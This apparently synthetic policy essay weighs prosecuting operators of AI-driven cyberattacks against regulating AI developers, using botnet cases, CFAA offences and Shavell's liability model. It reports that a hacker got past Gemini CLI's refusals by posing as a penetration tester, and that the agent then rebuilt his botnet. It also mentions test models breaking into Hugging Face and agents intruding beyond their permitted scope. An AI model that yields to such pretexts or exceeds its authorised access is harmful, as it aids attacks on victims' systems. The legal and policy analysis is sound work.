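# Holding operators liable for AI-driven cyberattacks as an alternative to regulating AI

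## Botnets, AI agents and the people who could be held responsible

Under operator liability for AI-driven cyberattacks, the state prosecutes the person who uses an AI system to attack a computer, or the victim sues that person. The companies that build AI take on no special duties. This approach is modelled on how governments deal with botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Prosecutors charge the people who run botnets, but governments do not require a licence to write networking software.

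This approach relies on conduct rules, which forbid an act whatever tool the person uses. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), for example, forbids unauthorised access, which means entering a computer, or a part of it, without a right to do so. The ban applies whether the intruder types every command or sets an AI model to work. Technology rules, by contrast, impose duties before any harm occurs on those who build, test, release or give access to AI systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce the serious risks they find, whether or not anyone has misused the models.

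A country can hold operators liable for AI-driven cyberattacks and also regulate AI. The dispute is over whether liability alone would be enough. For that, the law must forbid the act, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, investigators must find the person, a court must be able to try them, and the penalty must be heavy enough to deter others.

### How a botnet works

To build a botnet, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the network and sets its goal) installs malicious software on other people's devices without their permission. The engineers' association IEEE lists phishing emails, unpatched software and weak passwords among the usual routes. Some streaming boxes and digital picture frames are infected before anyone buys them and may stay infected even after a factory reset, according to the FBI's public warning *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026).

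An infected device, called a bot (unrelated to chatbots), contacts a command server, registers itself and waits for instructions. One person can use that server to direct a very large number of devices at once, often without their owners' knowledge. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Infrastructure Caught in a Botnet* (2025) points out that attackers get anonymity as well as scale, because the hostile traffic comes from strangers' homes and offices.

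Botnets are commonly used for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. The operator orders the bots to send traffic to one target at the same time, which leaves it unable to serve real visitors. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, whose operators had taken over more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and home routers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), prosecutors alleged that Aisuru alone was used to issue more than 200,000 attack commands. The largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, and some attackers demanded money.

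Many botnet operators rent out the devices they hijack. The people behind the four botnets sold access to theirs, and their customers launched attacks too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet* describes an earlier case, in which the same Alaskan prosecutor's office charged a 22-year-old over a botnet for hire with victims in more than 80 countries. In May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported; the Justice Department put some victims' losses above $1 million. The single American count against him is aiding and abetting computer intrusion, a form of secondary liability, or responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's offence or civil wrong. Secondary liability suits botnet rental because the person who infects the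 devices may not be the one who chooses the victims.

### What an AI agent changes

The malicious program on a hijacked camera sends traffic to whatever address it receives and makes no choices of its own. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A person gives it a goal, and it chooses and carries out the steps towards that goal with little human direction.

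One small case shows that division of labour unusually clearly. A Russian-speaking hacker known as "bandcampro" controlled eight computers in a dental clinic through Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for the command line. Security researchers obtained the logs of some 200 of his sessions, from 19 March to 21 April 2026, and analysed them in TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*.

He made the decisions and wrote them in plain Russian. He told Gemini that he was an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems, and told it to drop its safety warnings and save any passwords it found. He asked which of the clinic's machines were online and what interesting files the front-desk computer held. When security software began to block connections to his command server, he decided to move to a new set-up and began with one short instruction to study the migration.

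Gemini did the rest of the move, including the repairs when things went wrong, and the new server was running six minutes later. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) and other reports repeated the six-minute figure, but the infected computers did not all reconnect until two hours and forty minutes after the instruction. He had taken a break in the meantime, and the old server was still running alongside the new one. Gemini identified the conflict between them, and he shut down the old server on its instructions.

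Over the month, he wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI wrote 89%. TrendAI credits Gemini with all of the coding and running of commands, about 80% of the design and 90% of the fault-finding. The last two figures are judgements, so they are only approximate. In the migration session alone, Gemini also made 59 suggestions he had not asked for. Gemini refused when he asked for a self-spreading program that would infect as many machines as possible. When he could not get round a refusal, he moved on to something else. At other times Gemini declined a request but then suggested how he could do the job by hand.

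The botnet had only eight computers, far fewer than Kimwolf, and TrendAI estimated that an experienced developer could have written the code within a day. With Gemini, the operator did not need to be an experienced developer or hire one. Using Gemini did not make it less clear who was responsible, because he wanted access to the clinic's computers and database and used the agent to get it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a wider set of cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The cases are operations that the company cut off between December 2025 and August 2026. In four of the hacking cases, very different attackers used similar methods.

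| Attacker | What the people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking spy operation with apparent state links | Chose each target; adjusted the automated workflows | Ran phishing and parts of the break-ins; rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Set broad goals, then sold the data or demanded payment | Did nearly all the work in one theft of over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours |
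| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Built the system, used its output and stepped in during some intrusions | Searched security products for unknown flaws, even while the owners were away |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Went after European political parties, media and think-tanks; published stolen personal data | Scouted targets through teams of agents, reviewed code and helped to develop a new way in |

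The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, wrote that investigators can therefore no longer confidently treat sophisticated work as the mark of a state, as they long had. The techniques were familiar, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched equipment, but the cost of labour had fallen.

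This evidence is limited because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, says that they are not typical misuse, and sees only what happens on its own service. Other reports offer some support. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving towards using AI on an industrial scale. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic also examined 832 accounts that it had banned over the course of a year for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk attackers had once stood out by their technical skill but now stood out by how they orchestrated AI.

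The more useful finding for liability is that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning them into money in the September cases. Nor did an attack's autonomy reliably indicate how much damage it did. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. So far, a person with an obvious criminal purpose has usually been closely involved in the crime.

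### Who is involved in an attack

The operator of a botnet or an AI agent is whoever runs it and sets its goal. Bandcampro was the operator in the dental-clinic case. A rented botnet may have several operators, because a customer who picks a target and launches an attack is running the network during that attack.

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model, such as Google for Gemini or Anthropic for Claude. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did. It can't monitor an open-weight model in this way, because the model's parameters are public and anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, as OpenAI was when models it was testing internally broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that became public in July 2026.

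Attackers also need servers, which they often rent from hosting companies that know little about their customers. Bandcampro's new command server ran on a rented virtual machine. Hosting companies can also help the police. In the March 2026 operation, the U.S. Department of Justice seized virtual servers and thanked Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and many other firms for their help.

Criminals can also make the owner of an infected device, such as a television box, "appear responsible", in the FBI's words, by routing their traffic through it. Most such owners have done nothing worse than buy a cheap gadget or install a free app. A few have signed up to an app that pays them for spare internet capacity, though they often do not realise that criminals are using it. An AI company's customer is in a similar position when a thief steals their API key, a code that gives paid access to a model.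 Whatever the thief does with the key appears under the customer's name and on the customer's bill. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his or her campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

The victim is whoever suffers the intrusion or the flood of traffic, and may also be a device owner, as the dental clinic was. In a DDoS attack, the two are usually different parties, such as the owner of a camera in one country and the owner of the website it helps take offline in another.

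### What the operator knew and intended

Most crimes require both an act and a state of mind. The prosecutor usually has to prove the state of mind, called mens rea, which is what the defendant intended, knew or disregarded. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, explains that under the CFAA the defendant must have acted knowingly or, in some circumstances, intentionally. Courts look for knowledge and intention in people, so when an AI agent carries out the break-in, they have to ask what the people behind it knew or intended.

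Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network. If the manager in charge told it to, she intended the break-in. If she had seen it go outside the company's network in earlier trials and ran it again without limits, she was probably reckless, meaning she knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk of harm. If the danger never occurred to her, but a careful manager would have seen it, she was negligent.

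Wilful blindness lies between recklessness and knowledge. The manager would be wilfully blind if, for example, she believed the agent was probably inside the supplier's systems and switched off its activity log to avoid finding out. Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a court can treat a defendant as though she knew a fact if she believed it was highly probable and took deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough, as the National Law Review noted in its account of the ruling. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the standard could apply in every federal criminal case in which knowledge is at issue.

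Alston & Bird uses these terms to distinguish three situations. In the simplest, the operator orders the attack. The agent is then a tool, and the firm expects courts to treat it like any other hacking software. The dental-clinic botnet belongs here. So do the extortion cases in Anthropic's report, because the operators' goal was theft, even though they often gave only general directions and did not understand the systems their agents were searching.

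Liability is harder to establish when the operator gives the agent a vague, apparently lawful goal and the agent breaks into a system while pursuing it. A break-in that an agent chooses as a step towards its goal, without a person telling it to, is called an autonomous intrusion. Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether the break-in was so foreseeable, given what the operator knew of the agent's abilities, that deploying it amounted to knowing participation. That would stretch the meaning of "knowing" considerably, because foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and *Global-Tech* held that even awareness of a serious risk is less than knowledge. Prosecutors would have a better argument in wilful blindness, but only against an operator who actually suspected what was going on and took steps not to learn more.

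The last case is an attack that nobody expected. A security agent with permission to test one defined set of systems bypasses access controls and enters a third party's systems. The CFAA may well forbid the entry, but there may be nobody who intended it or knew of it. As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the Act for an agent's autonomous hacking. Their analysis assumes that the agent has no history of such behaviour. An operator who ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly gave the agent excessive permissions would find it much harder to claim that the attack was unexpected.

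## The case for punishing attacks instead of regulating AI

People who would rather punish attacks than regulate AI usually have a deliberate attacker in mind, such as the man who ran the dental-clinic botnet. They argue that the same model helps attackers and defenders, and does harm only when somebody misuses it. Breaking into computers is already a crime, whatever the tool. They also argue that rules on how companies build models are hard to write, soon go out of date, and burden lawful users while criminals ignore them. On this view, governments should focus on catching attackers.

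Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made a similar argument for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules on them. He compared AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but it has no separate regime for making hammers. The firm made the same argument in its recommendations for the national AI Action Plan.

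The idea also has academic supporters. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer rules on the use of AI to rules on its development, though they make an exception for transparency requirements. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) urges lawmakers to take liability seriously. It points out that Western governments have usually let a technology develop before regulating it, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

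### The same model for attack and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the first premise with a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker collects personal details from social media, writes a persuasive email and uses the stolen password to get in. The model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the plan exists only in the attacker's own code. The developer must either train the model to refuse all such requests, which deprives honest customers of a useful tool, or let it help some criminals. Bandcampro exploited this lack of information when he told Gemini that he was an authorised penetration tester.

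Defenders need the same abilities. Google, for example, found possible security flaws in open-source code more effectively by adding language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input to see what breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan note in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that fuzzers and similar tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

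But some requests are much closer to an attack than others. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, separates analysing a weakness, writing a demonstration that it is real, and carrying out a working attack. It then scores how much of the remaining work a model's answer would save someone attempting misuse. Developers can use the results to find models that help too readily with risky requests and models that refuse legitimate defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that refusing whole topics is too crude, and proposes judging each request on several dimensions of risk and benefit. If developers can make these distinctions even roughly, limits on models need not block everything defenders use.

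AI can also strengthen both attackers and defenders but help attackers more. Strengthening both sides therefore doesn't rule out new net risk in cybersecurity, as a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* claims it does. A bank with a large security team may gain as much as its attackers do, but a rural clinic with no security staff gains little from a tool nobody there has time to run.

### Punishing the conduct

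Perault next argues that a law should target the harm itself. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls rules on development a "bank shot", an indirect way to hit the target. It gives the example of fraud, which a government can try to prevent by prosecuting fraudsters or by asking everyone who builds a tool that might help them to assess that possibility in advance. The firm thinks prosecution is more likely to work.

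"Regulate use" is ambiguous, however. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball separates three approaches. Governments can require approval for the most advanced models, write rules for each setting in which people use AI, or apply general laws against murder, theft and fraud regardless of the technology. Ball prefers general laws, and illustrates the difference with the EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, which has medical and safety exceptions. A teacher can lawfully guess a pupil's mood from his face, but might break the law by asking a chatbot to do so. The distinction matters less for hacking, since breaking into someone else's computer is wrong with or without AI.

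Perault writes that existing law contains no exceptions for AI. *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, similarly maintains that agencies already have enormous power to find and punish those who misuse AI. This is largely right for deliberate attackers, and it is the strongest part of the argument.

The advocates accept that a prohibition only helps if someone enforces it. Perault says that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need help sharing information. The a16z liability guide goes further and warns that without capable enforcers, liability rules "become paper tigers". It also concedes that officials can verify compliance paperwork more easily than they can prosecute harmful conduct, which makes rules on development tempting when enforcement is weak. A government that adopts the case for conduct rules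 therefore also needs to fund investigators and prosecutors.

### Objections to rules on development

A rule on AI models has to define which models it covers and what they must not do. Perault objects to laws that sort models by the mathematics used to create them, because a criminal is equally liable for fraud whatever the model's size. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that testing before release would require a regulator to predict every setting a system might operate in and every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules made in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that scholars have neglected what should happen after such harms occur.

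Neither of these works concludes that governments should leave AI companies alone. The Fortune article proposes continuous evaluation in place of a single certificate. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepts that rules on models or uses may miss the most worrying risks, and suggests regulating the large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. The difficulty of defining a dangerous model is a good reason to be careful about licensing models, but a weaker reason to rely on punishment alone.

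Another objection to regulating AI is the cost to lawful businesses. Perault writes that heavy rules protect the companies that already dominate the market, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and a startup can't. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly argues that if makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. His argument applies to suing developers as much as to licensing them.

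Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Cars are an example on the other side. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Governments later held manufacturers responsible too, and drivers who cause crashes are still liable.

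Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rules on leading developers cannot keep dangerous abilities from criminals for long, because open-weight models are only months behind. Limits on release would then restrict companies that build tools, while attackers moved to other models. This is a serious point, but the evidence so far is mixed. Bandcampro used Google's service, and the attackers in Anthropic's September report used Anthropic's. Many criminals have so far preferred more capable models to less restricted ones, and Google and Anthropic would have to follow rules on AI even if criminals ignored them.

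### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains both halves of the argument. Section 4, which deals with attackers, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing federal criminal law against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such a break-in to commit another crime (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It names the CFAA, the wire fraud law, and a law on fraud with identity documents. It also mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

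The order creates no new offence, and an executive order could not do so on its own. Section 4 only changes the priority that prosecutors should give to conduct that was already a crime on 1 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for this task, but gave agencies 30 or 60 days for the others. The order also depends on existing appropriations, so it does not provide the extra enforcement money that a16z considers essential.

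Section 3 directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under Section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing new models.

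Section 3(c) of the order prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it does not remove powers they have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service points out that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, August 2026) reports on a conference in Colorado where panellists described officials using existing laws against AI-driven cyberattacks, and the administration using export controls to pressure AI companies. So although the order clearly states the policy of punishing attackers, the government that issued it has not relied on that policy alone.

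A major developer can decline to take part in the voluntary review described in section 3, a weakness the Congressional Research Service also identifies. Before the President signed the order, Kapoor and Narayanan were fairly relaxed about the rumoured plan for voluntary testing. They thought that, if done well, it could give defenders time to prepare for a new model's abilities.

### Shavell's test for choosing between liability and regulation

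In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. He identified four factors that determine which works better.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people engaged in an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. It works less well when they couldn't pay for the harm, because someone with few assets has little to lose from a lawsuit. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. People who expect never to be sued also have little reason to take care. Administrative costs matter too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a liability system costs money only when harm occurs, while regulators generally have to work whether or not it does. But lawsuits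 are expensive, and by several estimates the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives.

The two middle factors have a simple mathematical form, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out. Let x be the amount that someone spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of precautions and expected harm:

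x + p(x) × h

Now let q be the probability that the victim sues and y the injurer's assets. A self-interested injurer who is liable for the harm will minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the operator's assets, y, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose that an intrusion would cause $100 million of harm, that the operator has $2 million, and that the victim has a one-in-ten chance of finding and suing him. If the intrusion happens, he will pay $200,000 on average, so he will take precautions suited to a harm one five-hundredth of the real size.

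A court can correct for a low chance of being sued by raising damages. If only one injurer in ten faces a claim, making that one pay ten times the harm restores the right incentive on average. But in this example the operator would owe $1 billion and have only $2 million. Higher damages work against people who are hard to catch and rich, and few hackers are both.

Regulation is also flawed in the model, because the regulator can't see how risky each party is and so sets one standard suited to the average. Low-risk parties then spend too much on safety and high-risk parties too little. This is a more exact version of Perault's complaint about startups.

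Shavell wrote about accidents in general, so applying his factors to AI-driven hacking requires some judgement. The table applies them to a criminal in another country, a company that carelessly lets its agent break into someone else's system, and an AI laboratory whose own agent does the same.

| Factor | Criminal abroad | Careless company | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The criminal knows the plan; a company hosting the model may see parts of it | The company knows what access it gave the agent, but may understand the model poorly | The laboratory knows the model best; security agencies may know more about the systems at risk |
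| Can the injurer pay? | Seldom, and courts struggle to seize assets abroad | Often, for a limited break-in; a small firm may not be able to | Better than most, but not for every conceivable attack |
| Might the injurer escape suit? | Very likely | Possibly, if the victim cannot tell whose agent it was | Less likely after a public incident, though the laboratory holds much of the evidence |
| What does administration cost? | Cross-border cases are expensive; rules on models impose costs on many innocent people | Suits arise only after harm, while inspecting every company that uses agents would cost a great deal | There are few leading laboratories, so inspecting them is comparatively cheap |

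Lawsuits are poorly suited to criminals abroad, who often can't pay damages and are likely to escape being sued. Shavell lists criminal punishment as one answer to the first problem, because people who can't pay can still be imprisoned. It helps less with the second, since the police have to catch them first. How much arrests deter other attackers is an empirical question that can't be settled with Shavell's model.

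Safety regulation is not automatically better either. Shavell's model assumes that people must meet the safety standard before they may carry on the activity, but a criminal will hack without meeting it. Regulation can affect him only through someone else, a possibility Shavell mentions when he discusses holding a party with some control over the injurer responsible for the harm. A developer has some control over a criminal who uses its service, but none over one who runs an open-weight model.

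The advocates' argument is strongest for careless companies. Such a company knows what its agent can reach, usually has money or insurance, and wants to stay in business. A regulator would struggle to write one sensible rule for both a bank's agent and a florist's. Insurance can add some supervision because, in Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can observe a customer's precautions will charge careless customers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurers can police only what the law makes their customers liable for.

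The choice of liability rule matters. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks proper, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can lead people to take the right amount of care each time they do something risky, but to do it too often. Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution, and each run of its agent still has a tiny chance of causing an intrusion. Over a million runs the remaining risk may be large, but the company does not pay for it and so has no reason to run the agent less often.

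Courts also make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage firms from entering a market or inventing things, and that clear safety standards can encourage them to do so if compliance reduces or removes their liability. This reverses a16z's usual argument, since a startup might prefer a rule it can follow to a lawsuit whose outcome it cannot predict.

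AI laboratories fit the liability model less well than their wealth suggests. In an extension of his model, Shavell divides the harm into a part that only the injurer understands and a part that only the regulator understands. If injurers underestimate the second part, liability alone leads them to take too little care, and a safety standard can correct this. The classified tests in Executive Order 14409 would give the government knowledge of this second kind. A laboratory may know better than anyone how its model behaves but not know which power companies still run the software that the model can break into.

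Laboratories also differ from the other two because outsiders carry out most attacks that use their models, though not the Hugging Face break-in. When a customer uses a model to rob a company, a16z's liability guide would have courts presume that only the customer should pay, unless the developer was clearly at fault. The guide also proposes that lawmakers consider capping damages in AI cases and barring claims after a set period. These proposals may protect startups from ruinous lawsuits. But they would also weaken the liability that is meant to replace regulation, because they would reduce what developers expect to pay for harm, and in Shavell's model that expected payment is their only incentive to be careful.

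In Shavell's basic model, liability alone is best only if victims always sue and injurers can always pay in full. If those conditions fail moderately, the best policy combines liability with a safety standard lower than a regulator would set without liability. If they fail badly, regulation alone does as well as the combination. The careless company comes close to meeting both conditions. A laboratory whose model could contribute to very large harms probably fails them moderately, which would justify some rules on AI, though lighter ones than if nobody could sue.

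### Harm that comes before the punishment

Critics object that punishment comes too late. Imprisoning the person who stole a clinic's records doesn't make the records secret again, and if an attack shuts down a hospital, some patients may die before the trial. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, among others, prefer rules set in advance because they may prevent harm, while lawsuits may only compensate for it.

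The threat of punishment also works in advance, which partly answers the objection that punishment comes only after the harm. A company that expects to pay damages for a break-in has a reason to prevent it, which is why Shavell treats liability as a way to reduce risk. The objection is strong where the threat is weak, and it gets stronger as the possible harm grows. Once the harm exceeds everything the operator owns, making it ten times worse adds nothing to what the operator expects to pay. A few attackers who do not fear arrest, such as a foreign state's hackers, could be enough to cause harm that large.

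The fullest reply is Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They argue that restrictions on release would delay attackers by a few months at most, unless governments also restricted open-weight models and decided which research people could publish. Nuclear controls are somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. A policy that depends on keeping models away from criminals could therefore fail suddenly if someone finds a cheaper way to train one.

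Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make the targets harder to damage, an approach they call resilience. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in losses, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to get the same kind of help with security, including AI systems that search their networks for weaknesses before attackers do.

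This is a good answer to the claim that only rules on AI can prevent harm. It is a weaker defence of relying on punishment, because resilience is a separate policy with its own large costs. Delaying a model's wider release also still has some value. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, giving only defenders access for three months could help a great deal, provided that the hospitals use the time to install repairs.

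Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change will be painful. They recall that in the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they expect AI to put poorly defended institutions at risk. They allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame a political system in which it is easier to act against a few AI companies than to pay for better security in thousands of schools and hospitals.

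## How hacking law applies to someone who attacks with AI on purpose

Perault's claim that existing law contains no exceptions for AI is easiest to check in the case of a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to break into computers. In the United States, prosecutors would mainly rely on the CFAA. Congress passed the first version in 1984 without AI agents in mind, so whether the Act covers such an attack depends largely on how general its wording is.

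### Protected computers and unauthorised access

Most of the offences a botnet operator commits concern a "protected computer". The term covers computers used by banks and the federal government, as well as any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Courts read that as any computer connected to the internet. Berris concludes that smart appliances and fitness trackers qualify, so the cameras and video recorders in a typical botnet do too. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a computer outside the United States also counts if its use affects American commerce.

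The intruder must also have entered "without authorization" or gone beyond the access they had. The Act doesn't define authorization, and for years courts disagreed over whether it covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money, though his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to see that information in at least some circumstances.

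The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, such as a password. It left open whether a contract or workplace policy can also be a gate, and lower courts have differed since. One federal appeals court decided that collecting data from public web pages is not unauthorized access, even after the site's owner has sent a cease-and-desist letter. A trial court in Utah thought a jury could find against someone who had guessed the addresses of pages that had no password but were obviously meant to be private. AI agents can guess many addresses very quickly, so this disagreement may matter more in the future.

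*Van Buren* doesn't help an operator who takes over strangers' cameras, because he has no right to access them. It is more useful to him in a dispute with the AI company. Bandcampro lied to Gemini about being a penetration tester, but Google let him use the service, so the lie alone was probably not unauthorised access to Google's computers. The French-speaking hacktivist who ran a campaign on stolen API keys is in a weaker position, having had no right to use those accounts.

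### The offences a botnet operator commits

A botnet operator usually commits several CFAA offences at once. They differ mainly in what the prosecutor has to prove about the defendant's state of mind.

| Offence | Mental state | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intended the unauthorised access | 1 year; 5 years if done for profit or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
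| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knew of the unauthorised access and intended to defraud | 5 years |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program or command and intended the damage | 1 year; 10 years if it causes a listed harm; 20 years for serious injury; life for a death |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage | 1 year; 5 years if it causes a listed harm |
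| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intended the access; no mental state about the damage | 1 year |
| Extortion, (a)(7) | Intended to extort money or something else of value | 5 years |

The longer terms for serious injury and death apply if the defendant causes the harm knowingly or recklessly, or attempts to cause it. A previous conviction under the Act raises most of the other maximums to 10 or 20 years.

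Prosecutors charge obtaining information more often than any other hacking offence, and it is the easiest to prove. Reading information on a screen counts as obtaining it. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to get into the computer without permission, but not that the defendant wanted the information or planned to use it.

Fraud also requires that the break-in further the fraud and that the defendant gain something of value. An appeals court reversed one man's conviction for looking at confidential records because the evidence suggested he was only curious. Use of the computer can itself be the thing of value, but only if that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. An operator who hijacks one cheap camera would gain far less than that.

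The damage offences cover both infecting the devices and using them to attack. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. A federal court in New York has read this to include making a computer follow commands from someone other than its owner, so a hijacked camera can be damaged even if it still works normally. Flooding a website with traffic also counts. An appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who launched a DDoS attack on Boston Children's Hospital.

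Causing damage intentionally or recklessly is a felony, a crime with a maximum of more than one year in prison, if it leads to one of six listed harms. One is damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. This threshold suits botnets well, because a prosecutor can meet it by counting infected devices, without finding any owner who lost much money. The others are losses of at least $5,000 in a year, actual or potential interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to government computers used for justice, defence or national security. The dental-clinic botnet had only eight computers, too few to meet the threshold, but it might well qualify as interference with patients' care.

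Extortion covers a threat to damage a computer, a threat to steal or reveal information from it, and a demand for money to undo damage. The last includes ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Berris, the prosecutor may not have to show that the victim paid or that the defendant intended to carry out the threat.

The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Attempts matter a good deal for AI agents, which can attack many targets with little effort and fail at most of them. For the more serious damage offences, a court considers the harm a failed attack would have caused if it had succeeded. A person who orders an agent to infect 5,000 cameras can therefore still be guilty of the felony if security software stops the agent after nine.

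### Why the AI agent counts as a tool

These offences depend on what a person intended and caused, so a person can commit them without carrying out every step. The intentional-damage offence applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission" of a program, information, code or command. Someone who tells an agent to install malicious software on cameras causes that transmission, even if the agent writes the software and picks the cameras. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), supports the same result. It punishes a person who wilfully causes an act as if he had performed it himself, provided the act would then have been a crime.

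Software that selects its own targets is nearly as old as the Act. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He did not choose each machine it entered, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Berris notes that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Morris's worm followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can devise a method its operator has never heard of. But that operator, like Morris, has still released a program to enter computers he had no right to enter.

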